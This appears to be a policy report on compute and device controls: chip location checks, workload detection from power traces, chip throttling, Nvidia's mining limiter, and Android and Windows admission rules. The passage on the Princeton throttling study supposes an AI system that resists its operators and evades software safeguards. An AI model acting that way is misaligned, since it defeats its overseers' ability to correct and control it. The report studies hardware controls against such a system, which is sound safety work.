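#### Arguments over the Act

Supporters argue that the checks need little new technology. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, notes that advanced chips can already prove their identity and that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, disagreed in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

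Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. Still, after the 30 November announcement, it is hard to argue that the basic check is infeasible. It is still fair to call the check "untested" against determined smugglers, on bad networks and across the whole world.

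Opponents also question how useful location data is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location is informative only in context. A user in Beijing might rent a chip located lawfully in Singapore, and a location check would find nothing wrong. This is a good reason not to rely on location checks alone. According to a former White House official whom Shepardson and Freifeld interviewed, the December bill covers rented access separately by having Commerce require a licence for remote use of AI chips.

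In a law journal note, Shao (2026) accepts the bill's aim but argues that its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms could harm the US chip industry without stopping smugglers. The June text addresses enforcement by making any breach a violation of the main export-control statute. Much of the ambiguity remains, because Commerce would still decide what counts as reliable verification.

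Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. "Periodic" audits need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. The deadlines are also long for such a fast-changing field. Unannounced visits would fix the audit problem, but they would be harder on small sites than on large companies that have compliance staff.

The effect on honest owners depends mostly on who chooses the method. Heritage says companies could pick the method that suits them, and CAIS Action Fund points to audits as the option for data centres without an internet connection. But the June text lets Commerce vary the required mechanisms by region and by party, so the list does not entitle an owner to any particular method. Commerce could require timed replies in a region with few landmarks. Signed statements are also easier for American companies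 to use than for a foreign university, which Commerce would first have to accept as reliable.

### From reporting a location to disabling a device

IAPS describes several ways a regulator could respond to a failed check. It could send investigators, or the chip could have a "region lock" that disables it completely when nobody can verify its location. A milder lock would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explained the failure. For the laboratory in Hanoi, whose chips never moved, the same failed check could mean an awkward visit from investigators or the end of its weather model. Makers of other equipment have tried location locks, and some of their customers learned about the locks only when the equipment stopped working.

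#### Newag's trains

In 2022, several Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them for the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie. SPS hired security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' computers. They found code that immobilised a train after it had stood idle for a set time. One version contained the GPS coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors and locked only trains standing there. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of controls in the driver's cab that released the lock.

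Newag denied installing any such lock, suggested that hackers had tampered with the software, and sued the workshop and the researchers. If the researchers are right, the rule harmed the competitors it was meant to harm. But the operator had bought the trains outright, and its passengers lost services because of a dispute over maintenance. The rule was not in any manual the operator's staff could have checked, and the fault looked like poor work by SPS until somebody read the code.

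#### Deye's inverters

The Chinese company Deye makes inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that a house uses. Another company, Sol-Ark, had the right to sell Deye's products in the United States under its own brand. In November 2024, some Americans who had bought Deye-branded inverters through other sellers found that the inverters had stopped working. The screen showed a message that they could not use the inverter in their country and should return it to the supplier.

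Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic authorisation check, denied that staff had switched the inverters off by hand and pointed out that the models lacked US safety certification. Certification matters for equipment connected to a home's wiring, but the check also protected an exclusive sales agreement, and it took effect after customers had paid for the inverters and come to depend on them for power. Deye could have refused to activate the inverters at installation, so that buyers could return them before relying on them.

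#### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX needs to know roughly where each Starlink terminal is to connect it to its satellite internet service, so it can switch service on or off by area. In September 2022, the company refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the service had never been active there and that he did not want the company to be complicit in a major escalation. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage shut off in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

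By early 2026, Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries and were mounting some of them on attack drones. SpaceX could not block service in Ukraine without also cutting off Ukrainian soldiers, hospitals and businesses in the same areas. It first cut off terminals that moved too fast, which also affected Ukrainians who had terminals on their own vehicles or drones. In February, Ukraine introduced a register of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected those that were not on it.

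Ukrainian officials said the measure badly disrupted Russian communications. It also cut off some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered terminals they had bought privately or received from volunteers. The measure relied on a list of registered terminals because location alone could not distinguish the two sides. A regulator would face the same difficulty with AI chips if a smuggler and a lawful user worked in the same city.

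#### DJI's flight locks

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, has instead relaxed its location limits. Its drones used to refuse to fly in zones around US airports and other sensitive sites. Pilots authorised by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), including emergency services, still had to ask DJI to unlock their drones. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of these locks with dismissible warnings based on FAA data. The company argued that operators are responsible for their own flights.

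The change removed a second permission that authorised pilots should never have needed, but it also removed a barrier to careless pilots. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision, citing substantial evidence that automatic locks had improved aviation safety. DJI announced the change days after a small drone hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service.

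## Limits on particular computations

A chip that passes a location check can still do prohibited work, so some proposals restrict the computation itself. A chip or data centre could count operations and stop at a cap, recognise forbidden jobs from their power use and network traffic, slow the links that let many chips work together, or slow parts of individual chips. Most of these methods exist only in papers and simulations, but Nvidia sold graphics cards with such a limit in 2021 and 2022 to discourage cryptocurrency mining.

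### Counting operations against a cap

Larger training runs need more arithmetic, so a regulator can express a limit as a number of operations (single additions or multiplications). The simplest count needs no new hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe how a cloud provider could estimate it from billing records:

*operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved*

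They estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at that number of operations. On the same assumptions, the weather laboratory from the earlier examples would need about 230 years to reach the threshold with its 64 chips, so a cap at that level would not affect the laboratory.

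The estimate gives only an upper limit for any single job, because a customer can divide the same chips among many jobs. Suppose 100 research groups share one university account and each uses 10^24 operations. The account reaches 10^26, although no group has trained a model with close to that many operations. Providers can get a better estimate from counters on the chips or from the data moving between chips, but they still can't be sure that every operation contributed to a given job.

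A chip could also do the counting itself. The usage allowance in an operating licence runs down whatever the chip is doing, whereas enforcing a cap on one training run would require adding up the operations of thousands of chips and excluding their other work. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and that extra logic could compare these with a licence's maximum. This is the cheapest on-chip design, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner, because the counters exist for debugging and firmware can access them.

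Some proposals would have the chip halt automatically at the cap. If a lawful developer's cap was 2% too low, the run would stop with 98% of the work done and paid for. Counting operations also measures only how much arithmetic a chip has done, and 10^24 operations could be used to train a language model or to run several years of climate simulation.

### Recognising a job from its power and traffic

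Training leaves physical traces that other work often lacks. In each training step, chips run the model on some examples, calculate how its parameters should change and then update them. Inference, the use of a finished model, involves only running the model. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so a chip's power draw dips briefly. When many chips train one model together, they also pause to exchange results, and the power draw of the whole data centre rises and falls about once a second.

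A classifier is a program that learns such patterns from labelled recordings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

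The 95% accuracy that Ansari reports for cooperative settings, where nobody disguises a job, is weaker evidence than it appears because the test included only AI training jobs. Ansari takes the figure from Heim and colleagues, who credit it to *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss and colleagues, 2022). That study used monitoring data from a computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelled part of the data as 3,430 AI training jobs from ten families of neural network. The classifier had to identify which kind of network each job was training, so the test could not show how often a classifier mistakes other work, such as a climate simulation, for AI.

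#### Why most flagged jobs can be lawful

Even if a classifier really were right 95% of the time, most of the jobs it flagged could be lawful when prohibited jobs are rare. In the opening example, 100 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs were prohibited. The classifier flagged 95 of them and 495 lawful jobs, so 84% of the flagged jobs were lawful.

This example assumes that the classifier errs equally often on lawful and prohibited jobs, which cannot be inferred from its accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in this data centre, where 99% of jobs are lawful. The false-positive rate is the share of lawful jobs that the classifier flags. On a test with equal numbers of lawful and prohibited jobs, a classifier could reach 95% accuracy by catching every prohibited job and flagging 10% of the lawful ones, or by missing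 10% of the prohibited jobs and flagging no lawful ones. Of the 9,900 lawful jobs in the example, the first classifier would wrongly flag 990 and the second would flag none.

Ansari found no false-positive rates for power monitoring, but two later studies provide related figures. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. On 30-second stretches of data, it was 98.2% accurate, caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector tested on the simulated power draw of a whole data centre. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings. The table applies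 these rates to the same 10,000 jobs, assuming that all training is prohibited and all other work is lawful.

| Classifier | Prohibited jobs caught | Lawful jobs flagged | Share of flagged jobs that are lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with 5% errors | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 99 | 303 | 75% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 96 | 99 | 51% |

The table also assumes one decision per job. If a classifier with a 3.06% false-positive rate checked an hour-long job every 30 seconds, it would make 120 decisions. If the errors were independent and a single flag were enough to trigger a report, about 98% of lawful hour-long jobs would be reported.

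A sensible system would combine observations before reporting anyone. Kimpson and colleagues tested a method that accumulates evidence over a day, and it raised a false alarm in 3 of 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. But combining observations reduces only random errors. If a classifier consistently mistakes a site's activity for training, longer monitoring would strengthen the false evidence. Kimpson and colleagues also tested five kinds of activity that trained no model but had a rhythm similar to training, including a repetitive non-AI program, regular bursts of inference requests and the cycling of a power controller. Three different classifiers scored every one of them as training in at least 97% of recordings.

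Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless patterns for each facility, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for noise from their instruments. Someone would need access to the site to compile the list, and a lawful user with a new kind of program would remain at risk until its pattern was added.

#### Who is most at risk

Besides climate simulation, Ansari names molecular dynamics (modelling how atoms and molecules move) and financial modelling as work that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish from AI training. Additional readings help tell them apart. Rahman and Tajdari included scientific computing in their tests, and when trained on all nine chip models, their classifier made no mistakes on new runs of undisguised jobs. The 3.06% rate comes from a harder test that also contained disguised training. A classifier that must also detect disguised training will probably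 flag more honest users.

Unfamiliar programs are harder to classify. When Rahman and Tajdari held out one ordinary job at a time and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Their inference and non-AI recordings came from fewer than 60 workloads, far fewer than a large cloud provider's customers run. An unusual simulation written by a researcher is therefore more likely to be misclassified than a company's popular chatbot.

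Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. They recommend looking only at customers with enough chips for frontier training, asking them to declare what they are running, and investigating further where the classifier's result is uncertain. Suppose that only 300 of the 10,000 jobs are large enough to matter, including all 100 prohibited ones. At the same 5% error rate, the classifier would flag 95 prohibited jobs and 10 lawful ones, so fewer than one flagged job in ten would be lawful. The classifier would never examine the weather laboratory's job. Narrowing the search this way helps honest users more than any improvement in accuracy in the table.

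### Slowing the links between chips

Limiting the speed of links between chips can restrict large training runs without any need to identify what the chips are running. These runs depend on thousands of chips exchanging results at every step, so slow links make them impractical. Each chip could hold a signed list of the chips in its approved group, exchange data with those at full speed and communicate only slowly with any others. The owner could run anything that fitted within one group, but could not join many groups into a large cluster.

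Suppose chips training a model with 70 billion parameters have to exchange two bytes per parameter at each step, or 140 gigabytes. The exchange takes about a third of a second at 400 gigabytes a second but 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second, so a step that normally lasts about a second would last more than two minutes. The actual amount of data depends on how the developer divides the model among the chips, but the delay would recur at every step, and a training run may need hundreds of thousands of steps.

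The H100's traffic counters could be a starting point, since Ansari notes that a licence could set a maximum for them too, but they would have the same weakness as the operation counters. Regulators have already used link speed as a criterion. The US export controls of October 2022 restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips, and the 2023 executive order required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking.

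Such a limit could hamper scientific simulations more than many commercial AI services. A weather model usually gives each chip one region of the map, and chips with neighbouring regions have to exchange values along the shared borders throughout the run. The laboratory's 64 chips would work normally in an approved group of 64. But if one failed, its replacement would be slow until somebody signed a new list. If the laboratory borrowed another 64 chips for the storm season, the two halves could not work efficiently as one machine. The limit would hardly affect a company that serves a chatbot from many small, separate groups of chips.

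### The Princeton throttling study

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton University proposed slowing AI work inside the chip. They were mainly concerned with an AI system that resists its operators and gets around software safeguards. Shutting down the whole chip would stop such a system, but also everything else running on it, so they looked for a less drastic method that could be turned up or down during a run.

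They concentrated on memory because an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Each processor core has a small, fast store called shared memory, and a larger store, the L2 cache, serves the whole chip. When a language model reads a prompt, it reuses the same data, so it slows down if the cache is too small to hold them. When it writes an answer, it does little arithmetic on each piece of data, so it slows down if the data take longer to arrive.

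Ma and colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and reduced its memory resources in steps. These are the results for the four methods they preferred, at the deepest cut:

| Resource | Deepest cut | Speed lost reading a prompt | Speed lost writing an answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | One-eighth of normal | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache delay | Eight times normal | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
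| L2 cache response rate | One-eighth of normal | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | One-eighth of normal | 63% | 17% | None |

A task takes five times as long after an 80% loss of speed. According to the paper's summary, each method requires fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit. Two of the designs slightly exceed that number, but the addition is still negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. All the cuts took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's speed, and the smaller cache was the slowest.

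#### Effects on other work

Ma and colleagues also ran six ordinary programs from scientific computing, graphics and data conversion under the same cuts. The three L2 methods slowed these programs much less than they slowed the language model, while switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything. Limiting access to shared memory was mostly selective too, but it slowed the program FDTD3d, which repeatedly updates each point in a three-dimensional grid from the points around it. Many weather models do the same kind of calculation, so the laboratory would have reason to prefer one of the L2 methods.

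The throttle slows any computation that depends heavily on the restricted resource, whether or not it involves AI and whether or not it is dangerous. A translation service and a model attempting a cyberattack would lose about the same share of their speed on the same throttled chip.

The evidence is also preliminary. Nobody has built the four methods into a real chip. The study simulated an A100, which is older than the Hopper and Blackwell chips, although Ma and colleagues expect the pattern to hold because newer chips organise their memory similarly. The six small sample programs cannot represent all scientific computing. Because the study measured inference, it does not show how much the cuts would slow a prohibited training run.

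Ma and colleagues leave open who or what would trigger the throttle. A detector on the chip might do it, but that would require a better understanding of what happens inside AI models. The detector would also face the base-rate problem, since almost all the work it monitored would be harmless. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a signed command, which would give it much the same power as an authority that issues operating licences.

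The controls would be invisible to software so that an AI system could not switch them off. If they slowed a chip by mistake, its owner might not be able to tell this from a hardware fault. A read-only log would help the owner, and it need not give an AI system any control over the throttle.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's 2021 mining limiter combined a classifier with a throttle. Graphics cards were scarce at the time, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid those who contributed computing power to its network. On 18 February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that its new RTX 3060 card would mine Ethereum at about half speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. The company would sell separate cards to professional miners.

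The company also had commercial reasons. Smith (2021) noted in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that mining cards sold for higher prices. If miners bought fewer gaming cards, fewer used ones would also compete with new cards when the boom ended, as used cards had in 2018.

#### How it worked and who lost

The card's driver looked for specific features of the Ethereum algorithm. According to Smith, these were easy to distinguish from games and even other computing, because Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory. Smith had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060. That is one reviewer's experience, but it suggests a limit can be accurate when it targets a single, fixed algorithm. AI training is a harder target because developers keep changing it and it has more in common with other heavy computing.

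The limiter also affected some other currencies. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that it acted on Ethereum's family of algorithms but not on other kinds of mining. This family included the algorithm of Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency that split from Ethereum in 2016. Lowyat.NET's *Latest NVIDIA Drivers Remove LHR Limiter From GPUs* also named Autolykos, another mining algorithm.

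Nvidia aimed the limit at professional miners, but people who bought a card for games and mined overnight to help pay for it also lost about half their proceeds. These buyers were the customers Nvidia wanted, so this was wrongful exclusion under the stated purpose. It happened because the driver checked the computation and could not identify the buyer. People who relied on cheap used cards also lost out, because Nvidia's mining cards had no display outputs and miners could not later sell them to gamers.

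#### Nvidia's own mistake

In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter by releasing a test driver for software developers. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* found that the driver lacked the complete limiting code. Nvidia said in TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* pointed out that the limiter had lasted less than a month. Checking signatures would not have stopped the driver, because it did come from Nvidia.

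Nvidia restored the limiter on RTX 3060 cards that shipped from mid-May and extended it to new versions of three other models later that month. The firmware on these cards did not work with older drivers. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, promised that the three models would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate" on the box and that cards already sold would keep their full speed. Buyers of those models could therefore learn of the restriction before paying, but Smith found that few if any RTX 3060 boxes mentioned it.

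#### The end of the limiter

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system without mining, which left the limiter without a purpose. Nvidia removed it in a driver released the following month. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October that the release notes did not mention the change, and suggested that Nvidia wanted to clear its remaining stock.

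PC Gamer doubted that explanation in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), because mining was no longer profitable and miners had largely got around the limiter. In its test, an RTX 3080 Ti mined Ethereum Classic at 75 million attempts a second with an older driver and 103 million with the new one. For about four weeks after Ethereum's switch, the limiter slowed only people who mined other currencies, and it stayed in place for anyone who did not install the new driver.

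## Operating-system checks on programs, developers and users

Nvidia's mining limiter checked what a program computed, regardless of who ran it. Operating systems more often check who wrote a program, what hardware it will run on and, under a new Californian law, how old the user is. They can therefore block a harmless program because its author will not show an identity card.

### How a system admits a program

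In the strictest arrangement, a developer registers with the operating system's maker, receives a certificate, signs the program and may also have to submit it for review. When a user installs or opens the program, the system checks the signature and certificate and confirms that the maker has not revoked the certificate or the program.

Apple does all of this for Mac software from outside its App Store. A developer pays $99 a year for membership, which includes a signing certificate, and uploads each release to Apple. An automatic scan looks for known malware and signing errors. If it finds none, Apple issues a signed ticket that the developer can attach to the program. Apple calls this notarisation and has required it by default since early 2020:

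*allow = (certificate from Apple) AND (nothing revoked) AND (program notarised)*

Mac users can still open a program that fails by approving it in the system settings.

Android traditionally asked for much less. Developers made their own keys, and no authority had to certify them. The signature showed only that an update came from the same signer as the version already on the phone. Anyone who wanted an app from outside Google's store, which Android users call sideloading, had to permit that source and dismiss a warning:

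*allow = (signature valid) AND (same key as any installed version) AND (user permits the source)*

An anonymous developer could therefore reach almost any Android phone for nothing, and so could a thief.

Apple's stricter method has not kept out all malware. In August 2020, security researchers found that Apple had notarised adware posing as a Flash Player update, and Apple revoked the developer's certificate. The method has also delayed legitimate programs. Macs check with an Apple server that a developer's certificate is still valid, and Apple designed this check to fail open, so that programs still run if the server cannot be reached. One day in November 2020, the server was reachable but very slow, and programs took minutes to open on connected Macs, while offline Macs ran them normally.

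The fee also keeps out some developers of free software, who would have to pay $99 a year to give their work away. Apple waives it for charities, schools and public bodies in many countries, but informal groups of volunteers don't qualify.

Since March 2024, Apple has had to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the European Union, but it still notarises their apps, and its staff also review them. In June 2024, the developers of UTM SE, an app that runs old PC software on a phone, said that Apple had refused to notarise it for rival stores. Apple reversed its decision the next month. The developers' identity was never in doubt, so developers who prove who they are can still be refused where the platform's owner also reviews the program.

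### Google's developer verification

In August 2025, Google announced that certified Android devices would start allowing users to install only apps registered by a verified developer (Frey, 2025, *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*). Certified devices ship with Google's services. They make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source apps (reported in The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*).

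Frey compared the rule to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app.

#### The scam and the malware figures

Forsythe (2025), in *Android developer verification*, describes the kind of attack Google wants to prevent. A caller tells the victim that their bank account is in danger and talks them through installing a "verification app". The app reads the phone's notifications, including the codes the bank sends to confirm a login, and the caller empties the account. Google can block the app after identifying it, but the criminals can release another immediately. Forsythe argues that the attack would be harder to repeat if they had to use a real identity each time.

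Frey wrote that Google had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on apps in its Play store. By March 2026 the figure had grown to over 90 times, according to Google's *Android developer verification*. These ratios don't show the absolute risk. If one Play installation in a million were harmful, 90 times that rate would be about one in 11,000, but if the Play rate were one in 10,000, it would be about one in 111. The figures also combine all outside sources, so they don't show whether F-Droid, which inspects and builds the apps it distributes, is more dangerous than Play.

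*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) also cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that consumers lost $442 billion to scams in a year. That total includes many scams that need no app. The threat is real, but none of these figures measures how much of it an identity check would remove.

#### What a developer has to supply

According to Google's *Introducing the Android Developer Console*, a full Console account costs $25, and the developer must upload a government identity document and confirm a phone number. Individuals may also need proof of address, according to Google's *Android Developer Verification*, which sets the accepted documents for each country. The account is linked to a payments profile with the developer's legal name and address. The developer then registers each app's unique identifier.

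To verify their identity as Android developers, organisations need registration papers, a representative's identity document and a D-U-N-S number, issued by the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet. The name on the registration papers must match the Dun & Bradstreet record. Google's *Verify your Android developer identity information* gives unsupported documents as the main reason that verification fails. Government bodies don't need a D-U-N-S number if they apply to Google's support team with an official website or email domain. A volunteer project that isn't a legal entity has no registration papers, so one of its members would presumably have to register in their own name and take responsibility for everyone's work.

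Google added a free account for students and hobbyists that requires no government identity document. The account originally let them share apps with up to 20 devices. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has raised the limit to 50. That is enough for family and friends, but a volunteer whose bus timetable app has 300 users in one town would need a full account and would have to provide the same documents as a commercial developer.

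#### The route for experienced users

Google's first announcement had no exception for users who wanted unregistered apps. After complaints, Google promised one in November 2025 and began releasing it in August 2026. According to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the user switches on a setting in the phone's developer options, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

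The steps fit the scam well because restarting the phone ends the scammer's call and any remote access, and the wait gives the victim a day to ask somebody else. The scammer could still call back the next day. Users who choose the indefinite setting go through this only once, although they still see a warning with each unregistered app. The delay matters most to people who need an app immediately, such as a tool for getting round a government's sudden block on a website.

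Apps installed from a computer with the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for programmers, are exempt from the wait (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). This exemption helps programmers, but not people whose phone is their only computer.

#### F-Droid's objections and Google's replies

F-Droid said in September 2025 that the plan would end the project in its current form. F-Droid inspects developers' public source code, builds the apps and usually signs them with its own key. It cannot force thousands of independent developers to register with Google, and it refuses to register their app identifiers itself because it believes this would take away the developers' right to distribute their own apps.

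Google has since made registration easier. Pogorelec reports that, according to Google, it takes less than ten minutes, and that Google has published a guide for apps in open-source catalogues. Forsythe also announced an interface through which an app store can register apps on a developer's behalf, with the developer's permission. This could save F-Droid's contributors much work, but it doesn't help when a developer has stopped answering email or refuses to deal with Google.

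F-Droid also argued that the check was unnecessary, because Google's Play Protect service already scans phones and disables known malware from any source. Keep Android Open (2026), a campaign against the plan, made the same argument in an open letter in February and pointed to other protections, such as the isolation of each app from the rest of the phone. Forsythe's point about criminals who release a new app after each removal is a reasonable reply, since a scanner has to recognise an app as harmful before it can stop it. But Google has verified developers on Play since 2023, and F-Droid is right that Play has repeatedly hosted malware. An identity check can make crime harder, but it doesn't stop criminals who borrow, buy or steal an identity.

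The EFF is more worried about developers who have good reason to stay anonymous. It gives the example of someone who writes an app that helps dissidents avoid surveillance, in a country where distributing it could lead to prosecution. This developer may have the valid passport, $25 and ten minutes needed to meet every requirement, but doing so would give Google a record that their government might demand. The EFF also warns that authorities will use any control over app distribution to block apps they dislike. It cites ICEBlock, an app for reporting the movements of US immigration officers, which Apple removed at least partly in response to government threats.

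Critics suspect that Google also wants to control its competitors. Holwerda (2026) reports in *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification* that LineageOS, an alternative Android system, declined to guess at Google's reasoning and wrote that "both things can be true at once". LineageOS does not include Google's services, so its users avoid this check, though Play Integrity may still prevent some of the apps they install from running.

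#### What has happened since 30 September

The check took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google had first planned to cover every app on certified devices in those countries, but the check initially applied only to apps from the stores of Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Google plans to begin the worldwide rollout in January 2027 and extend the check to all other sources over several months.

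| Forecast | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| F-Droid: registration will end the project as it exists | F-Droid still operates and has brought out a new version of its app, but the check does not yet cover its catalogue |
| Google: verification will make scams harder to repeat | Registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations, a figure that does not measure scams |
| EFF: volunteers and developers at risk will leave Android | Registration totals do not count people who gave up |

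Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, reports that the new F-Droid app is the project's largest update in ten years. The update is good evidence that the project has not given up, but weak evidence against F-Droid's forecast, which concerned a stage that has not begun. Google's forecast is equally untested, because the scam it described uses an app from outside the stores and the first stage checks only apps inside them.

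The 99% figure counts installations rather than apps, so it could be high even if most apps were unregistered. Suppose that 1,000 popular apps have a million installations each and 100,000 small ones have 50 each. If only the popular apps were registered, they would account for 99.5% of installations, although 99% of the apps would be unregistered. Forsythe wrote in June that verified developers had registered over 99% of their apps on Play. For the rest of Android, he gave no count of apps, only "a large majority of installs".

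In June, Google began automatically installing the software that performs the check, so it is already on most phones. F-Droid called it a virus that might have infected 4 billion devices in its July post *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware*. "Virus" is a misleading word for a system component that Google announced publicly. But F-Droid also objects that owners cannot disable the software, which is a fair complaint about a control added years after they bought the phone.

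### Windows 11 and the security chip

Windows 11, which Microsoft released in October 2021, checks the PC before installing. It requires version 2.0 of the TPM security chip, firmware that supports secure boot and a processor on Microsoft's list, which mostly begins with models from late 2017. Microsoft set these requirements to protect against malware that steals passwords or hides beneath the operating system. Even malware that has taken over Windows cannot copy the keys in a TPM.

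Microsoft said that a set of security features, including secure boot and disk encryption, had cut malware by 60% on test devices. Because Microsoft tested the features together, the figure does not show how much the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) contributed or whether the reduction would have been much smaller on older processors.

Estimates of how many PCs Windows 11 shuts out vary widely. The research firm Canalys put the number at 240 million in December 2023, about a fifth of the PCs then in use. The US consumer group PIRG estimated up to 400 million, and a Dell executive told investors in November 2025 that about 500 million could not run Windows 11. These rough figures cover all the requirements, and the TPM is often not the obstacle. The software firm Lansweeper examined about 30 million business devices in 2021 and found that roughly 56% had an unsupported processor.

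Many owners of slightly older PCs had a suitable TPM but an unsupported processor. Microsoft excluded nearly all of Intel's seventh-generation chips, but made an exception for one in its own Surface Studio 2, a desktop computer it was still selling. It said that this chip qualified only in certain devices with modern drivers. The exception suggests that Microsoft drew the line between safe and unsafe hardware partly according to which machines it wanted to support. Other owners could meet the requirement without knowing it, because their TPM was only switched off in the firmware settings, which most people never open.

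Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Consumers could get another year of security updates for $30, or free if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account. In the European Economic Area, Microsoft dropped the backup condition after consumer groups objected, but owners still had to sign in with a Microsoft account. Businesses could buy up to three years of updates for each PC. The first year cost $61 and the price doubled each year, for a total of $427 over three years.

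The extension reduced the harm, at least temporarily. But an owner who could afford neither a new PC nor the fee, and did not want a Microsoft account, was left with an unpatched computer. The rule was meant to make PCs safer, but it made that computer less safe unless its owner was willing and able to switch to Linux.

### California's age signal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) in October 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As signed, it requires an operating system to ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account. If the user is a child, a parent answers. App developers must request the user's age bracket when the user downloads and opens an app, and the operating system sends one of four: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

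The Act does not require anyone to prove their age, so people without accepted identity papers can comply. This is an advantage over laws that make websites inspect documents. Apps also receive only the user's age bracket, not their date of birth. Without proof, however, the age information is less accurate, because a parent can enter a false date and a child who borrows an adult's account will appear to be an adult. When he signed the Act, Newsom asked legislators to address accounts that several family members share.

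This is a modest addition for Apple, Google and Microsoft, which already run user accounts. But the 2025 text covers any person or entity that "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system for a general-purpose computing device, with no exception for volunteers. Many Linux systems have only local accounts, which exist on one computer and which the project's developers never see. Programmers could fairly easily add an age question to the installer, but it is harder to say who is responsible when a hundred people in a dozen countries wrote the system, or when someone else removes the question and distributes the altered copy, as open-source licences allow.

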